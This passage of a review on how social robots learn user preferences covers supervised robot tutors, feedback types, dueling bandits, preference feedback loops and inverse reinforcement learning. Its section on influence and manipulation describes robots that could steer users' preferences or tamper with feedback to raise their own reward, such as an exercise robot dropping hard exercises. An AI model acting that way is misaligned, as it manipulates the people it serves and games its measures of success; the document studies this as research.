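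The best recent evidence comes from an AI tutor without a body, which Chung and colleagues (2026) tested in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a randomised trial during a five-month programming course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same tutor, The Hechinger Report explains, but it chose the difficulty of each problem to suit some of them and gave the rest problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. Personalisation raised exam scores by 0.145 standard deviations (p = 0.026). The students were volunteers and many were highly motivated, so the result may not apply to those who are struggling. The gain isn't directly comparable with Tega's much larger 0.69, because Tega's pupils took a test on words from the stories, while the students in Taipei took an exam on a whole course.

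### A robot that asks first

An adult can teach a robot much of what it would otherwise have to learn by trial and error. In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) tested a method called SPARC ("supervised progressively autonomous robot competencies"). At first the robot does only what a teacher tells it to through a tablet. It stores her choices and soon starts to propose its own actions, which she can allow or stop.

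They tried it with a small humanoid robot called NAO and a game about food chains for children aged eight to ten. The child moved ten animals around a large touchscreen and had to keep them alive by finding out what each one ate. The robot could nudge an animal towards its food, draw attention to something, remind the child of the rules, or offer congratulations or encouragement. It had 655 possible actions, counting every combination of animals and items. It described the situation with 210 numbers, such as each animal's energy and the time since the child last touched something. A table like Tega's would need more than 10⁶³ rows to cover these situations, even if each number could only be high or low.

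SPARC stores examples instead:

1. The teacher picks an action and marks on her tablet which items matter to it. The robot stores the action with only the relevant part of the 210 numbers, and gives it a reward of 1.
2. Twice a second, the robot compares the present situation with its stored examples and finds the closest one for each action.
3. It estimates a reward for each action from how close that example is and whether the teacher approved of it. If the best estimate is high enough, it proposes that action.
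4. The teacher can accept the proposal, which stores a new example with a reward of 1, or refuse it, which stores one with a reward of −1. She can also choose something else. If she does nothing, the robot goes ahead after a short delay.

This method is quick because it ignores most of the numbers. An example of congratulating a child might contain little more than the time since an animal last ate, so it will match whenever a child has just fed an animal, wherever the other animals are.

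A log of one minute with the 23rd child illustrates the teacher's job. The robot made eight proposals. She accepted two, replaced two with hints about food, and answered the other four by telling it to wait. One of those four was to congratulate the child, which was the right action but slightly too early. She chose it herself a second and a half later, just after an animal had eaten.

### What the teacher's supervision achieved

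Seventy-five children at two schools in Plymouth, England, took part in three groups of 25. In the supervised group, a psychology PhD student taught the robot while it played with one child after another, for a little over three hours in total. She didn't know how the algorithm worked or what the researchers hoped to find, though she later became a co-author. For the autonomous group, the researchers replaced her with a program that accepted every proposal the robot made. In the passive group, the robot gave instructions at the start but no help during the game.

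The autonomous robot used only types of action that the teacher had used, and its timing after a feeding matched hers. Children discovered more of the correct links between animals and food with either active robot than with the passive one. Senft (2018) reports in *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision* that game measures improved by 10 to 30%.

The robot learned to act like its teacher, but the study found no evidence that this helped the children learn more about food chains. In tests before and after the game, children gained 12% of the knowledge they had been missing when they played with the passive robot, 11% with the supervised one and 14% with the autonomous one. These differences are well within chance. Senft and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-written policy, or even a random one, might have done as well as the learned one.

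The robot also didn't learn much about any particular child. It pooled its examples from all 25 and kept no lasting record of individuals. In Andriella and colleagues' terms, this is closer to adaptation than to personalisation. Pooling also helps explain how SPARC handled such a large problem in three hours, while Tega started afresh with every child.

Supervision makes the robot somewhat more predictable. Its makers still can't say in advance what it will propose, but the teacher sees each proposal before the child sees the action. This protection depends on her paying attention, because the robot carries out any proposal she doesn't reject. Because she can veto proposals, she may also be partly responsible for those she lets through, which is part of the dispute over the responsibility gap.

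Once the teacher has gone, the makers have to rely on what the robot has stored. If it congratulates a child at an odd moment, an engineer can look up the example that matched and see what the teacher did that day, which isn't possible with Tega's averages. Describing the robot's whole policy is much harder. Senft and colleagues found it impractical, so they compared how often and when the robot used each type of action with its teacher and without her. Four of the five types it used regularly came up at clearly different rates once it was on its own. The researchers suspect that it reused some examples far more than others. A teacher who had watched it for 25 sessions would therefore still have misjudged how often it would take certain actions on its own.

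### What it cost in labour

The numbers of proposals the teacher accepted, proposals she refused and actions she started herself stayed roughly constant from the first child to the last. The researchers had expected her work to shrink as the robot improved.

Her diary helps to explain why. In the third session, the robot was making so many proposals that she was "skipping/cancelling all in order to avoid inappropriate suggestions". If she used the refuse button for this, the robot stored sensible proposals in its memory as mistakes. From about the twelfth session she trusted it more and found the work easier, and she could type notes while watching the tablet. Yet even after many sessions she wrote, "I still tend not to let it carry out its suggested actions", including valid ones. Another teacher might have let the robot act on its proposals sooner, and a robot that made fewer proposals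 would have given her more time to judge them.

As tested, SPARC needs one adult for each child, at least during training. This is a problem because one argument for robot tutors is that schools have too few adults for one-to-one teaching. A few hours of supervision might be worthwhile if the robot could then work alone for years, but the study did not follow the autonomous robot for that long.

Other projects have tried to get human guidance with less effort. In *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025), pupils judged a robot's answers in French exercises, and the robot learned from their judgements. Their feedback was accurate, and they needed less and less time per round in a game about parts of the body. In a grammar game, they kept consulting the help panel as much as before. A child can mark a vocabulary answer right or wrong, but could hardly vet a tutor's behaviour as the PhD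 student did. In *ELLA* (2026), adults give their guidance before the session. Parents choose the themes and four words to teach, and a robot uses generative AI to tell stories to children the same age as Tega's pupils. Ten families had the robot at home for eight days.

There is some evidence that robots do best with a teacher around. De Winter, Dodou and colleagues (2026), in *Social robots*, collected 146 studies of robots that taught cognitive skills. Where a robot assisted a human teacher, pupils did on average 0.88 standard deviations better than with a teacher alone. Where a robot replaced the teacher, the difference was −0.06, practically zero. Part of the advantage may come from having an extra helper in the room. Also, most schools that used a robot as an assistant would have one teacher for a whole class, and that teacher could not approve the robot's every move.

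## Activity and exercise robots: asking people compared with watching them

SPARC needed an adult teacher, but a robot can also get guidance from its user, either by asking or by watching. *Personalizing Activity Selection in Assistive Social Robots* (Maroto-Gómez, Malfaz and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods in a trial with Mini, a desktop robot designed to entertain older adults and give them mental exercise. The participants were 24 university students aged 20 to 30, who each used Mini for at least five 20-minute sessions within four weeks.

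Mini offered 15 activities: four kinds of photos, five kinds of video and six kinds of music. The researchers included two they expected people to dislike, photos of sad moments and plain noise. About half the time the student picked the next activity from a menu, and the rest of the time Mini chose it.

### How Mini learned

Mini's user model was 15 numbers, one for each activity, on a scale from 0 (dislikes it) to 5 (loves it). All started at 5 so that Mini would try everything. After each activity, Mini moved that activity's number halfway towards the latest reward, r (a learning rate of 0.5), as the corridor robot does with Anna's smile scores. Because each update halves the weight of everything before it, Mini can adapt when a person's tastes change.

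The researchers divided the students into three groups of eight, which differed only in where r came from. With explicit feedback, Mini asked for a rating from 0 to 5 after every activity. With implicit feedback, it never asked and used this formula instead:

r = 2·US + 2·AR + ET

US is 1 if the student selected the activity and 0 if Mini did. AR is 1 if the student let the activity finish. ET is 1 if the activity's duration was within one standard deviation of its average with other participants. With combined feedback, Mini asked for a rating about half the time and averaged that rating with the implicit score. Otherwise, it used the implicit score alone.

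The implicit formula and its flaws are easy to understand. When a student watches a comedy clip to the end, the clip gets a 5 if she picked it but only a 3 if Mini did, however much she laughed. If she selects noise out of curiosity and listens to the end, the noise also gets a 5.

### Which kind of feedback worked best

Before the trial, the students rated all 15 activities in an online survey. Maroto-Gómez and colleagues judged Mini by how closely its final values matched those ratings. The error in this table is the root mean squared difference between the two, in points. The next column, calculated from the published ratings, gives the error for a robot that learned nothing and rated every activity 3.

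| Feedback | Error | Error if every value were 3 | Correlation with survey | Activities per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 1.36 | 1.4 | 0.57 | 89 |
| Implicit | 1.66 | 1.4 | 0.18 | 104 |
| Combined | 0.77 | 1.3 | 0.81 | 143 |

Watching alone did worse than not learning at all. Asking alone gave a fair idea of which activities a student preferred, but the estimated values were hardly more accurate than giving every activity a 3. Only combining the two did well, and Maroto-Gómez and colleagues conclude that robots should use both.

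That may be good advice, but the result is a little odd, because ratings supplied only about a quarter of the combined group's reward on average. The rest came from the same implicit score that had failed on its own. Practice probably explains part of this. Every value started at 5, so an activity that seldom came up kept a high value whatever the student thought of it. Noise came up about eight times per person in the combined group, but only three or four times in the other groups. All eight students in the implicit group had rated noise 1 in the survey. Mini's final values for noise were above 3.6 for the five who heard it only twice, and below 2 for the three who heard it six or seven times. With more sessions, watching might have looked considerably better.

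Individual values can be misleading. One student's value for sad photos was still a perfect 5 because Mini had never shown that student any. Some published values are also hard to reproduce. In the explicit group, one student heard noise once and the value ended at 4.6, which a learning rate of 0.5 cannot produce from a whole-number rating. A rate of 0.1 could produce 4.6, but not another student's value of 1.4 after eight showings of sad photos, because even eight ratings of 0 would have left it above 2.

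Mini's better guesses also had little effect on which activities people were given. It chose activities at random, with probabilities based on their values, and its setting kept these probabilities close together. By the usual formula, an activity with a value of 5 was only 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one with a value of 0. Mini also favoured activities it had neglected. One student in the combined group heard noise 13 times and Latin music 10 times, though Mini's final values for them were 0.9 and 4.0. The student may have made some of those choices.

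The trial offers some reassurance about asking, because students whom Mini questioned after every activity did not spend significantly more or less time with it than the others did.

### Learning from choices between two exercises

A robot can also ask people which of two things they preferred, so they don't have to rate their feelings with a number. In another experiment, 40 adults, most of them students, each exercised for almost an hour with NAO, the small humanoid that Senft and colleagues used. The robot knew 25 exercises in five categories: strength, stretching, cardio, tai chi and meditation. With half of the participants, it did two exercises, asked which they had preferred, and used the answer to select the next pair. The others chose a category before every exercise, so their robot was customisable but did not learn.

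The learning robot used Double Thompson Sampling, which Wu and Liu designed to find the best of several options from noisy comparisons (*Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, 2016). Its user model is just a table of wins and losses, whereas other robots use pairwise choices to train a neural reward network. This invented example shows three categories after five comparisons. Each row shows how many times that category beat the others.

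| | Beat strength | Beat tai chi | Beat cardio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | – | 2 | 1 |
| Tai chi | 0 | – | 1 |
| Cardio | 1 | 0 | – |

The robot treats each record as evidence about the chance that the person will prefer one category to the other next time. Strength has beaten tai chi 2–0, so that chance is probably high, but two comparisons leave plenty of doubt. The algorithm represents the doubt with a beta distribution, a curve over the possible chances from 0 to 1 that gets narrower as evidence comes in. For a record of w wins and l losses it uses Beta(w + 1, l + 1), whose average here is 3/4. It then selects a pair as follows:

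1. It rules out categories that are very unlikely to be the favourite. After five comparisons, all three are still in the running.
2. It draws a random chance from the curve for each pair. Suppose it draws 0.81 for strength over tai chi, 0.58 for strength over cardio and 0.62 for tai chi over cardio. Strength wins both its contests, so it becomes the first exercise.
3. It makes fresh draws for the other categories against strength, leaving out any that have already proved clearly better. Suppose tai chi gets 0.30 and cardio 0.55. Strength against itself counts as 0.5. Cardio has the highest number, so it becomes the second exercise.
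4. The person does both and says which was better, and the robot adds a win to the table.

The random draws make the algorithm explore. Cardio and strength have each beaten the other once, so the curve for that pair is wide, and cardio often gets a draw above 0.5. A category that has lost many times rarely does. Once strength has clearly beaten every other category, the algorithm will pair it with itself, which here would mean two strength exercises in a row.

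The NAO researchers considered other algorithms, but those start by working through all the pairs repeatedly, which the researchers thought would feel like an interrogation. Their robot had time for only seven comparisons, while five categories make ten possible pairs. Even so, it put the person's favourite category first for 65% of participants, against 20% for random guessing. One of its worst failures was with a person whose favourite, strength, came up only once. In another case, the robot learned correctly from the person's answers during the session, but those answers contradicted the ranking the person gave afterwards.

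### Competence, warmth and control

People rated the learning robot as more competent than the one they controlled (6.6 against 5.4 on a nine-point scale) and as warmer (4.1 against 2.9). Both differences were about 0.8 standard deviations. They also scored it one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire that therapists use to measure how well they and a client work together. More of them volunteered for another session, but that difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

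Andriella and colleagues consider customisation potentially more transparent than personalisation, because the changes come directly from the user's decisions rather than the system's inferences. But the people in this experiment gave the customisable robot little credit for that. A company that relied on such ratings would have a reason to take decisions away from users.

The ratings don't show that learning caused the difference, though. The learning robot also took the lead, asked for opinions and repeated the answers back, while the other read out a list of categories before every exercise. A robot that asked the same questions and ignored the answers might have seemed just as competent. Hidden operators typed in what people said and steered the robot back into position, so both versions appeared more capable than they were. The groups did not differ significantly in how usable they found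 the robot or how open they were to its suggestions.

Some evidence also supports customisation. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) cites work in which people became more willing to accept a robot when they could choose its voice, personality, gestures or level of difficulty. Makers may be able to combine customisation with learning. The learning NAO asked for each preference and read out its ranking at the end, so people could at least hear what it had learned about them. Letting them correct that ranking would be a small step.

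In interviews afterwards, ten of the 17 people who had controlled the robot and described their strategy said they had tried each category once to see what was on offer. In the learning group, ten of 15 had compared how much they enjoyed the two exercises they had just done. A robot that treated each of the first group's selections as a preference would have counted curiosity as liking, and Mini's formula does this when it gives two points for user selection. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes related decision research showing that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them.

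### Preferences that change

Wu and Liu assume that a person's preferences stay the same. Their table gives old and new comparisons equal weight, so a win for cardio in January counts as much as a loss in June. The assumption can fail even within an hour, since a person may prefer stretching to cardio only because they have just done squats. Mini's rule gives older data less weight, but Maroto-Gómez and colleagues scored it against a survey taken before the first session. If a student grew tired of Latin music during the month and Mini's estimate changed to match, the change would have counted as an error.

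Baraka and Veloso (2015), in *Adaptive interaction of persistent robots to user temporal preferences*, tried to model such changes directly. Their robot, CoBot, ran errands around a building and could show a different light animation at each visit, which the user would rate. They described three kinds of user:

- The "conservative" user has one favourite, gets bored after a while and likes an occasional surprise, but not too soon after the last one.
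- The "consistent but fatigable" user has several favourites and wants a long run of each, without surprises.
- The "erratic" user has no favourites and is equally likely to want a change at every visit.

For the conservative user, the robot first shows every animation several times to find the favourite. It then repeats the favourite while tracking a moving average of the ratings, and shows a surprise when the average starts to fall. It learns how soon this person gets bored by recording how long each run lasted. *Effective Non-Verbal Communication for Mobile Robots using Expressive Lights* (Baraka, 2016) reports a simulation with eight animations and 350 visits. Conservative users got bored after 20 to 30 visits, and the robot's average estimate was 21 to 31. For erratic users, its estimate of the chance that they wanted a change was within 1.3% of the true figure.

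The robot met only simulated users, who behaved exactly as their profiles prescribed, and it knew in advance which profile each one had. Baraka acknowledged that nobody had yet tested whether the profiles describe real people. Learning would also have been slow in practice. The robot needs 80 visits to show eight animations ten times each before it starts to learn about boredom, and at one visit per working day, 350 visits take well over a year.

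### How a robot can create the preference it finds

In Baraka and Veloso's models, repetition makes people want something else, but it can also make them want more of the same. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people who chose between two things came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happened most often when they had weak or uncertain preferences to begin with. So when NAO asks someone to pick between tai chi and cardio, the answer may reflect both a preference they already had and one they formed by choosing.

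Suppose a companion robot offers its owner either music or a quiz every day, and she likes both equally, at 3 out of 5. Each time they do one activity, her liking for it rises by 0.2 through familiarity, and her liking for the other falls by 0.1. She then rates the activity honestly, and the robot moves its value for that activity halfway towards her rating. The robot always offers the activity with the higher value. On the first day the values are equal, so it chooses at random and picks music.

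| After day | Her liking: music | Her liking: quiz | Robot's value: music | Robot's value: quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

By the end of the week she clearly prefers music, and the robot's values also favor music. If the makers ask her whether the robot has understood her, she will say yes. But if the coin had landed the other way, she would prefer quizzes and would also say yes. Asking Anna, which was the check that the corridor robot needed, would not reveal that the preference depended on the coin toss.

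The outcome depends on how she responds to repetition. If doing an activity lowered her liking for it by 0.2, her rating on the first day would be 2.8, the value for music would fall to 2.9, and the robot would switch to the quiz. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) describes boredom as this kind of self-correcting negative feedback loop.

A robot can also get stuck when the person's tastes don't change. For example, she may always have liked quizzes at 4 and music at 3, but rate the first quiz 2 because she is tired that day. The robot's value for quizzes drops from 3 to 2.5, so it offers music from then on. Music keeps getting a 3, and the robot never corrects its value for quizzes. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) separates loops caused by unbalanced data from changes in preferences, because such loops can occur even when preferences are fixed.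 Exploration can fix the data problem, since another quiz on a better day would get a 4. If the robot has changed her taste, exploration confirms that she now prefers music.

Huang and colleagues propose treating social robots as recommender systems. Theorists have studied feedback loops in such systems most closely for online recommendations. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) models a user's interest in an item as something that can depend on past recommendations and the user's responses to them. It proves that under mild conditions these interests can drift arbitrarily far from where they began. *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems* (2021) shows that certain kinds of random variation in a person's interests prevent this drift. Nobody knows yet which model fits people who live with a robot.

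### Influence and manipulation

Franklin and Ashton (2022) argue in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* that robots which learn preferences are likely to change them too. People act on what the robot offers, and acting a certain way can create a preference for it. The robot might then steer people to suit its own objective, for example by making them more predictable and therefore easier to satisfy. Franklin and Ashton consider the risk of manipulation high because a robot's body and social presence make it unusually influential.

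The risk depends partly on how far ahead the robot optimises. Mini scores only the activity that has just ended, so changing what someone will like next month earns it no extra reward, although its choices may do that by accident. A robot that maximises a discounted sum of future rewards does earn more if its user becomes easier to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that standard reinforcement learning can create incentives to tamper with feedback in this way, even if nobody intends it. An exercise robot whose reward is enjoyment might gradually drop the hard exercises and get better ratings every week, while its user gets less fit. Andriella and colleagues give a similar example of a therapy robot that avoids necessary challenges to keep people engaged. They point out that the manipulation would then count as progress on the robot's own measures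 of success.

One reply is that all companions influence each other. Friends pass on their taste in music, and couples take up each other's hobbies. Kanwal and Tran add that schools and health campaigns shape preferences on purpose, often with good reason, and that any system that structures people's choices will favour some options over others. A robot with no influence on its user would be a strange companion and probably wouldn't be useful as an exercise coach.

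This reply is enough to reject the view that changing someone's preferences is wrong in itself, but it doesn't make every change acceptable. Andriella and colleagues would accept influence that serves the person's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal. A good friend's influence usually meets these conditions. The friend can also change in return, whereas a robot adapts its behaviour but keeps the reward function its designers gave it. If that function rewards time spent with the robot, the user's goals count only when they happen to coincide with it. In the music example, the robot aims only to offer what its owner likes, but she cannot refuse an influence she doesn't know about. She would be better able to refuse if the robot occasionally told her "we haven't done a quiz for a while".

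There is good evidence that robots influence what people do in the moment. Franklin and Ashton cite an experiment in which people changed their answers to match those of a group of robots. *A Systematic Review of Experimental Work on Persuasive Social Robots* (2022) found that how robots communicate and interact has fairly consistent effects, but that results for specific persuasive strategies are mixed, and it suggested more long-term studies. None of this shows that people's preferences changed. Franklin and Ashton go too far in concluding that any change in behaviour induced by a robot produces new preferences, since someone may go along with a robot once and think no more about it. Andriella and colleagues mention a care-home resident who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal. That preference must have come from living with the robot, but a single case of attachment to a companion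 product is not evidence about learning robots in general.

A robot's influence can also wear off. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), an autonomous car merged in front of human drivers to slow them down. At first they gave way, but over repeated encounters they learned to ignore or avoid it. This happened both with 45 people online and with ten in person. However, because the car was holding them up, these drivers had much more reason to resist than someone whose robot keeps playing pleasant music.

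Researchers could easily test this directly by giving people a robot that favours one of two equally liked activities, chosen at random, and measuring their liking for both before the trial and some weeks after the robot has gone. Maroto-Gómez and colleagues already had ratings from before their trial, so by repeating the survey at the end they could at least have checked whether the students had come to like what Mini played most often.

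## Inferring what a person wants from what the person does

Mini and NAO each learned which of a fixed set of activities someone liked. This knowledge doesn't transfer well to other tasks. For example, knowing that someone prefers tai chi to cardio doesn't help a robot assist them with cooking. Knowing something broader, such as that they avoid lifting their arms, would be more useful.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to look for a person's preferences. The robot watches the person's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, instead of getting one from a designer.

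In *Preference Learning in Assistive Robotics*, Woodworth, Ferrari and colleagues (2018) developed a version of inverse reinforcement learning for robots that help the same person with many tasks. They call it observational repeated inverse reinforcement learning (ORIRL). In one of their examples, a robot watches someone do shoulder stretches, infers that the shoulder is stiff, and later takes this into account when suggesting where to keep the cooking utensils.

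ORIRL builds on a method that Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) introduced in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In that method, the robot acts on the person's behalf, and whenever it does noticeably worse than the person would have, the person demonstrates what it should have done. Woodworth (2020), in the thesis *Assistive Healthcare Robotics and Preference Learning*, considers this unrealistic for patients at home. They would have to spot the mistake, recreate the situation where it happened, and show the best way to continue, perhaps with movements that the robot's body can't copy. With ORIRL, the person goes about their normal activities while the robot watches.

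### From behaviour to weights

The mathematics starts with a decision process, which has states, actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward. In the ORIRL experiment, a person chose exercises from a menu. The state was what they had done so far in the session, and an action was the next exercise. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as whether the person stands up and which part of the body the exercise works. ORIRL splits the weights for each task i into two parts:

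ωᵢ = θ + kᵢRᵢ

θ holds the person's general preferences, which are the same in every task. Rᵢ is what the task itself calls for, and the robot knows this in advance. kᵢ is how much the person cares about that task, which the robot has to infer along with θ.

Suppose someone values standing at 2, working on the back at 1, and every other feature of an exercise at 0. One day a therapist advises neck exercises, and following that advice is worth k to this person. A standing back exercise scores 3, and a neck exercise lying down scores k. They ignore the advice if k is 1 and follow it if k is 5, although their general preferences are the same.

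The robot finds θ and the k's by a max-margin method:

1. It adds up the features of what the person did in each task, giving later ones less weight.
2. It looks for the smallest weights that make the person's behaviour score higher than every alternative on its list. The required margin is larger for alternatives that differ more from what the person did.
3. Using these weights, it works out which behaviour would score highest, and adds that to the list of alternatives.
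4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the weights hardly change.

People don't always do what is best by their own lights, so the method lets their behaviour miss the margin at a price. In full, step 2 minimises

|θ|² + B·|K − d|² + C·(ξ₁ + ξ₂ + …)

K is the list of k's, and d is a positive default that the k's stay near unless the data support other values. Each ξ is the amount by which the behaviour in one task falls short of its margin. The designers choose B and C, which weight the second and third terms.

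Many other methods assume instead that people choose better options with higher probability:

P(action) = e^(α·Q) / Z

Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking the action, with later rewards discounted. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and α sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If α is 0, they choose at random. If α is 1 and one of two options is better by 2 points, they take it 88% of the time. Woodworth and colleagues used this formula only to score their results.

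### A week of exercise breaks

Four people aged 20 to 24, mostly students who sat at computers all day, took exercise breaks with Double, a wheeled robot with a screen on an adjustable pole. They had about two sessions each weekday. Double greeted them and showed advice from a physical therapist, and they then chose from 16 exercises, one standing and one non-standing for each of eight parts of the body. They could continue each exercise for as long as they liked and could ignore the advice.

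The researchers randomly assigned six versions of the therapist's advice. This was a good decision, because if the therapist had recommended back exercises every day, nobody could have told whether a person chose them out of preference or to follow the advice. The researchers also shuffled the order of the exercises on the screen so that a habit of pressing the first button wouldn't look like a preference.

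Woodworth and colleagues had no independent record of what the four people preferred, so they tested ORIRL indirectly. After each session, it predicted how long the person would spend in the next one. Its error fell over successive sessions, quickly at first and then more slowly. The estimate of θ also stabilized after about six rounds of calculation, and the inferred rewards assigned increasing probability to the choices people had made. For one person, ORIRL inferred a preference for standing and for back exercises.

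This is weak evidence that ORIRL had learned what people wanted. Double offered a break after five minutes of exercise and ended the session once the total passed ten, so part of what ORIRL learned about duration may have been the robot's timetable. The study did not compare ORIRL with a program that always guessed slightly over ten minutes, which might have done as well. The estimate of θ settled towards its final value, but that value could be wrong. The scores for people's choices seem to come from the same sessions that ORIRL had learned from, so they show how well it fitted those choices, not how well it would predict new ones. Double also never acted on the inferred preferences, so the study can't show whether doing so would have made it more helpful.

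Even with perfect predictions, it would be unclear why the person preferred the standing back exercise. The other one meant lying down on a mat, so the person might like to stand, might not want to lie on the floor, or might find it painful to get up again.

### The cup on the top shelf

Woodworth and colleagues mention in passing that some people can reach a high shelf when they cook and others cannot. In an imaginary example, Marta has a white cup on a low shelf and a blue cup on the top shelf. Her robot has watched her make tea on 50 mornings, and she has taken the white cup every time. Her choices alone do not show whether she prefers the white cup or cannot reach the blue one.

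The robot describes the blue cup with three features: it is blue, she has to reach up for it, and taking it would break her routine. It sets the value of the white cup at 0. Each row in this table is a set of weights that could explain her behaviour.

| Explanation | Being blue | Reaching up | Breaking routine | Total | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | −5 | 0 | 0 | −5 | Leave the blue cup where it is |
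| Difficulty reaching | +3 | −8 | 0 | −5 | Bring it down for her |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | −5 | −5 | Use it only when the white one is dirty |

With α at 1, a total of −5 means she has a 0.7% chance of taking the blue cup each morning and a 71% chance of never taking it in 50 mornings. The three explanations fit the data equally well, and another 50 mornings of the same kind would not change this, because the three features always appear together.

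Favoring small weights, as ORIRL does, doesn't help either. If the white cup has to win by 5 points, the smallest weights that achieve this are −1.67 for each feature. This answer is unique, but it gives all three causes equal weight, which matches none of the explanations. If Marta loves the blue cup but can't reach it, the robot will record that she mildly dislikes blue.

Woodworth recognises that preference and inability produce the same behaviour, but thinks the difference will probably not matter much for the robot's own actions, because the robot can predict what the person will do in either case. For Woodworth, the main reason to tell them apart is to warn a therapist if the person's condition changes. That warning is important, but the difference seems to matter for the robot's actions too. The robot can predict that Marta will take the white cup tomorrow without knowing whether she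 prefers it or is unable to get the blue one, so it still doesn't know whether to fetch the blue one.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) distinguishes between robots that only have to imitate a person and robots that have to understand what the person wants. The first kind can use any preferences that produce good imitation, while the second needs the person's true preferences. Marta's robot could learn to make tea exactly as she does from any row of the table, but it has to pick the right row to help her.

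### Many rewards, one behaviour

This problem is as old as the field. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out all the reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal, and found that there are usually a great many. Their simplest case assumes that the robot knows everything the person would do in every state, and that the reward depends only on the state. Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the main condition in a few lines:

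1. The person's behaviour is optimal if, in every state, no other action has a higher expected total reward.
2. The reward for the current state is the same whichever action the person takes, so it drops out. Only the expected value of the next state matters.
3. The condition is therefore P₁V ≥ PₐV for every alternative action a. V lists the value of each state, P₁ holds the probabilities of the next states under the person's own action, and Pₐ holds them under the alternative.

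The values in V are discounted sums of rewards, so doubling every reward doubles every value, and the inequalities still hold. They also hold if the same amount is added to every reward. These changes are harmless because the person's ranking of outcomes stays the same. But a reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the inequalities, since all actions then tie and any behaviour is optimal. Usually, so do many other rewards that rank outcomes differently from the true one. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the largest margin, and max-margin methods such as ORIRL's developed this idea.

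The assumption of noisy choice removes some of the ambiguity. If Marta were indifferent between the cups, she would take the blue one about half the time, and the chance of 50 white cups in a row would be less than one in a quadrillion. So the robot can rule out a reward of zero. It still can't tell how the −5 divides among the three features.

### When people make mistakes

The example so far assumes that Marta chooses what is best for her, with occasional slips. Real people also make systematic mistakes, which makes it considerably harder to infer what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by two unknowns, a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors. The robot sees only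 the resulting behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

They prove that any reward function at all is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line. For whatever behaviour the robot sees, there is a planner that produces it regardless of the reward, and this planner can go with any reward you like. Applied to Marta, the possibilities include these:

| How she chooses | What she wants |
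|---|---|
| She takes the cup she likes best | The white cup |
| She takes the cup she likes least | The blue cup |
| She takes the white cup regardless | Anything at all |

The second and third rows are absurd, and the natural reply is that a robot should prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and argue as follows:

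1. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour also generate it, so a program describing them can't be much shorter than the shortest program describing the behaviour itself.
2. The absurd explanations reach almost this minimum. "She does whatever she does, and wants nothing" adds only a few lines to a description of the behaviour. So does "she wants to do exactly what she does".
3. From any sensible explanation, one can make its opposite by reversing the reward and having the planner pursue the reverse of whatever reward it receives. This also adds only a few lines.

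Simplicity therefore can't distinguish Marta from someone who wants the opposite of everything she wants and always chooses wrongly. The realistic explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify each bias exactly. For example, it would have to include that irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the realistic explanation is longer, but they present this as a conjecture.

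A robot that acts on what it infers could serve the person badly. Its regret is the gap between what it achieves for the person and the best it could have achieved. Drawing on an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the robot does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes this regret at least half as large as the worst possible.

These results have limits. A program's length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The regret result describes a worst case, not what usually happens. And robots like Double don't search through all possible programs, because their designers have assumed that people mostly choose what they want.

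But that last point supports Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that designers have to assume something of this kind. They point out that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. If a neighbour saw Marta stretch on tiptoe for the blue cup and give up, the neighbour would conclude that she wanted it. This assumes that effort is a sign of wanting. Nobody could derive that from observations alone, because they would look the same if Marta strained towards things she hated. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this one "normative assumptions".

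### Changing the situation, or asking

If Marta chooses sensibly apart from some noise, a robot can learn more by seeing her in different situations. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, under one standard model of noisy choice, observations from sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant, which doesn't affect which option is better. Observing the same person with two different discount factors would also be enough.

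Small changes in the kitchen would be enough for Marta. This table shows the probability that she takes the blue cup, calculated with the weights from the earlier table.

| Explanation | Usual kitchen | Blue cup on the low shelf | Blue cup on the low shelf beside a new green one, white cup in the dishwasher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Difficulty reaching | 0.7% | 95% | 95% |
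| Habit | 0.7% | 0.7% | 50% |

One morning may not be enough to show which explanation is right. Suppose the robot starts with all three equally likely, and she takes the blue cup in the last situation. Dislike is then nearly ruled out, but difficulty reaching has a probability of only 65%, and habit still has 34%.

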